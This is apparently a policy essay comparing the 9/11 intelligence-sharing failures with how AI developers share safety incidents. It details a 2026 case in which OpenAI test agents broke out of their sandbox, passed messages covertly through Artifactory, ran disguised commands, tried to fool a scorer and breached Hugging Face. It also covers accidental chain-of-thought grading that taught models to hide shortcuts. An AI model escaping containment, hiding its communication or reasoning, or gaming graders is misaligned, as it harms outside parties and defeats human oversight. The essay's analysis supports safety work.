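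In January 2000, the CIA tracked two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia. It knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, and by March it had learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man went on a watchlist until late August 2001. That July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. A month later, FBI agents in Minneapolis had a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, detained. The headquarters managers the Phoenix memo was addressed to didn't see it until after the September 11 attacks.

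The Commission blamed this partly on rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigations, which FBI staff often thought were stricter than they were. It also found that agencies classified too much information and released it only to people who could show they needed it, and that nobody was responsible for following the case from one agency to the next. The Commission proposed replacing "need to know" with "need to share" and creating a national center where analysts from different agencies would pool their information.

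All four premises fit this case fairly well, though the last is uncertain even here. The Commission thought detaining Mihdhar and Hazmi could have derailed the plot. But when the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar, it treated the search as routine and gave it to an inexperienced agent.

Wider sharing later led to serious leaks. The State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department then cut the network off from its cables, which also ended much legitimate sharing. Giving every engineer at every AI developer a collection of working jailbreaks would carry the same risk. A short list of recipients is safer, but it may leave out someone who would recognize what a report means.

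The comparison with AI companies fails in two important ways. The CIA and the FBI worked for the same president, who could order them to cooperate, and they did not compete for customers. AI developers do, which gives them commercial reasons to withhold information, so a change of culture would do less to make them share it. AI companies also publish a great deal about their models, while intelligence agencies publish very little.

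The Commission had subpoena power and read the files of all the agencies involved, so it could show exactly which clues nobody had connected. Nobody has read the incident files of all the leading AI developers, so any claim about whether their combined information would reveal an undiscovered danger is a guess.

### Two studies of what companies disclose

Two studies have tried to measure sharing from public documents. Wang and colleagues scored the companies that signed the White House commitments by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of them about information sharing. Two researchers independently scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and the whole team settled those.

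| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Its forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| It shares nonpublic information with government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

All 16 companies met the first requirement because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government nonpublic information through the consortium, so they credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing such information, based on their testing agreements with the institute.

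These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that privately warned its rivals every week could get a zero. They are also out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their sharing agreement three months after the cutoff, and Google and Microsoft have since agreed to let CAISI test their models. At least four of the 16 companies would now probably meet the test for sharing with government. The study's most useful finding is still the gap between companies joining a forum and showing that they share anything about risk, because outsiders can't see how much information the Forum's members exchange.

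The other study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded what companies promise to do. Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The study scored these on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. On risk governance, which includes audits, oversight and transparency, the median was 20%. A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%, so most of the companies could promise much more without devising new practices.

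Stelling and colleagues also found that several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. A company with such a framework needs accurate information about its rivals, or it may relax its own rules because it is mistaken about theirs. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Better sharing can't fix that, because companies can't share information about risks they haven't looked for.

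Neither study shows whether a particular warning reached the people who needed it. Two cases from 2026 are better evidence on that.

### Who knew about the agents that attacked Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The announcement quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (OpenAI, 2026). With the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, readers can check how much secrecy between companies contributed to the incident.

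The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. They were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. But they could install software through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, and they learned to use it to leave each other messages and to get online.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
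| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access around then |
| June 27 | An alert reveals agents scanning OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI investigates a crash and finds that agents had taken control of Artifactory | OpenAI's incident responders, and JFrog a day later |
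| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| July 20 | The two companies match their evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

The last week of this timeline is a good example of stovepiping. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

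On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and reported that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had part of the explanation, and they combined what they knew in less than a day.

An earlier match might have protected OpenAI, though it would have come too late for Hugging Face. On July 19, agents in another ExploitGym run took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI blocked the test completely the next day. If the companies had compared technical evidence when they spoke on July 17, OpenAI might have stopped the test before that attack. It's unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the server address by July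 17.

OpenAI already had the information it needed to prevent the original break-in. In May, one team saw agents getting online. In June, on-call staff learned that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. But OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The company fixed some of the flaws and resumed cyber tests on July 7, and agents were online again the next day.

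This resembles the FBI's part in the September 11 failure more than the CIA's. The Phoenix and Minneapolis offices belonged to the same agency, and no agreement with another organization would have gotten the memo to the managers who needed it. Better communication between AI companies would likewise have done little to help OpenAI in June, because its own staff already had the most useful warning.

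Outsiders still had to wait for an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after the disclosure, executives at other AI companies were publicly asking for more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and published it 36 days after admitting its role. It released some information earlier, in updates to its announcement and a talk at the Black Hat security conference, but until the report came out, other developers that ran similar tests had only partial information about what to check.

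### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

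The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. In July, OpenAI said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, and its August report still described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. METR found that, within hours of setting up their main message board, agents had worked out how to generate correct answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

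The agents' goal matters to any developer that wants to prevent a repeat. The obvious precaution against agents trying to get the answers is to store the answers more securely, but if agents are trying to fool the scorer, the developer also has to protect the scoring system and the records of what the agents did. Agents had already found a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and they had used it at least once in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined.

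The investigation was much narrower than the 9/11 Commission's. It mostly covered July 7 to 13, so it left out the events of May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, notes that OpenAI's investigation process was also out of scope. Most public information about who at OpenAI saw which warning therefore comes from OpenAI. Its account is believable because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of it.

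OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from METR's report. METR said it had marked every place where OpenAI removed something important to the report's conclusions. More unusually, METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator that depends on invitations can combine evidence from several companies, but it has a reason to soften its criticism of all of them.

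### The same training error at three companies

In the second case, at least three developers mistakenly let a model's chain of thought affect its score during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Developers usually try to keep the chain of thought out of the scoring because a model that is marked down for writing that it plans to cheat can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If it learns to leave such plans out, people who monitor its reasoning lose one of their best ways of catching misbehavior.

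In October 2026, Dragan and Popa disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the training look much more effective than it was.

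Anthropic and OpenAI had already made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic's mistake affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built a system to detect the problem automatically, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of models in training. OpenAI announced this in about May 2026, five months before Google's disclosure.

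It is unclear whether Google's faulty training run came before or after these announcements. If it came before, the announcements were too late to prevent the error but could still have helped Google find it. If it came after, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked Google's own training code in response to a rival's announcement. Google's safety researchers follow this subject closely, so at least some of them had probably heard about the other cases.

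The general danger of penalizing a model's reasoning has been public since at least March 2025, when OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which a model penalized for thinking about cheating learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. By 2026, both OpenAI and Google had policies against penalizing a model's reasoning, and both broke them by accident. Anthropic made the same mistake at least twice, so even a company's own knowledge of the problem didn't reliably prevent a repeat.

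Sharing technical details and tools might have helped more. To avoid the error, a developer needs to know which part of the training software exposed the reasoning to the grader, and how to search old runs for the same fault. OpenAI's detection system would probably be more useful to its rivals than another warning. Sharing it would reveal little about how to build a better model, though adapting it to another company's software might take a lot of work.

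One accident might be carelessness, but the same accident at three leading developers suggests that training systems have become too complicated for staff to be sure what they are rewarding. The effects also seem to differ. OpenAI reported no clear evidence that its models had become harder to monitor, according to a copy of its announcement in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, while Google measured a large change. This may be because Google's penalty directly targeted the behavior the model then hid. To test this, researchers would have to compare what each grader scored, how often and for how long, but companies tend to treat such details as trade secrets.

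### Who can already combine the evidence

Information already moves between AI developers in several ways. People outside these companies can also sometimes combine evidence from more than one of them, as Redwood did in a public blog post comparing Anthropic's error with OpenAI's.

Developers share safety knowledge most visibly by publishing it. When a developer launches a major model, it usually releases a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on biological and cyber risks, outside testing, and whether the model deliberately performs badly on tests. Competitors can read these reports for free. Companies also publish research on methods that rivals can copy, including monitoring a model's written reasoning.

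Companies normally publish system cards when they release a model, though, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Under normal practice, nobody outside the company would have read a system card for it. Publication also tends to come late, so a report at launch may describe a training error from months earlier, after other developers have had time to make the same error.

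Employees also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. Such moves are common because California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. A researcher who changes jobs can legally use general skills and experience, such as a sense of which safety methods tend to fail. But confidentiality agreements and trade secret law restrict the sharing and use of specific findings, and a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly. For example, someone who left OpenAI in April 2026 would not have known about the message boards that its agents created in May.

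Outside evaluators come closest to what the 9/11 Commission wanted from a national center. The Decoder reported that by late July, METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Greenblatt helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and contributed to Redwood's review of OpenAI's training error. METR has since placed a team inside Anthropic. A few people therefore know a good deal about failures at more than one company. Government institutes do too, but it is unclear what they may share.

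These evaluators still see only what a company agrees to show them, and they also need the capacity to analyze it. METR's team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze about a week of activity at one company. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they described those agents as often unreliable. To connect the evidence in every developer's raw records, a center that received them would need far more people and computing power than METR used.

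Companies disclose some of what they know about AI risk, and researchers can already compare those disclosures. But nobody has both the duty to combine evidence from all the leading developers and the power to demand it. Researchers can't tell whether a company has kept the most important incident to itself.

### Is the shortage one of action?

Some of this evidence suggests instead that people in AI often know enough to act but don't. OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June that agents were using Artifactory in ways nobody had intended, and the test continued. Three companies made a training error whose danger was already publicly known. These people would have learned little from more sharing.

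Some warnings also have no effect because their recipients find them easy to ignore. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Governments and companies had already seen many smaller warnings, including the public demonstrations of AI hacking since 2024.

People act on information when it comes with proof of harm. On July 20, once the link to Hugging Face was clear, OpenAI blocked the test entirely. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had received signs of trouble for about two months, and the main change was that another company had been harmed and could say so publicly.

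The June decision also shows why it is hard to tell a lack of action from a lack of information. The staff who let the test continue knew about one alert. OpenAI's report doesn't establish whether they also knew that agents had been getting online since May. If they had known both facts, they might have recognized a pattern and stopped the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

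Sharing can also create pressure to act. An engineer who stops a test delays colleagues' work and may be wrong, while one who lets it run usually faces no consequences. If OpenAI had been required to tell a safety institute in May that its agents were reaching the internet, someone outside the company could have asked in June what it had done about it. The institute might have missed the significance too, since the reports would have described agents looking for missing files. Even so, a company that expects to be asked how it handled a problem has more reason to act on it.

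OpenAI has changed its procedures to make inaction harder. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags worrying behavior. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's new procedures call for notifying affected outsiders only "where appropriate", and they don't require it to tell other developers about an escape that harmed nobody.
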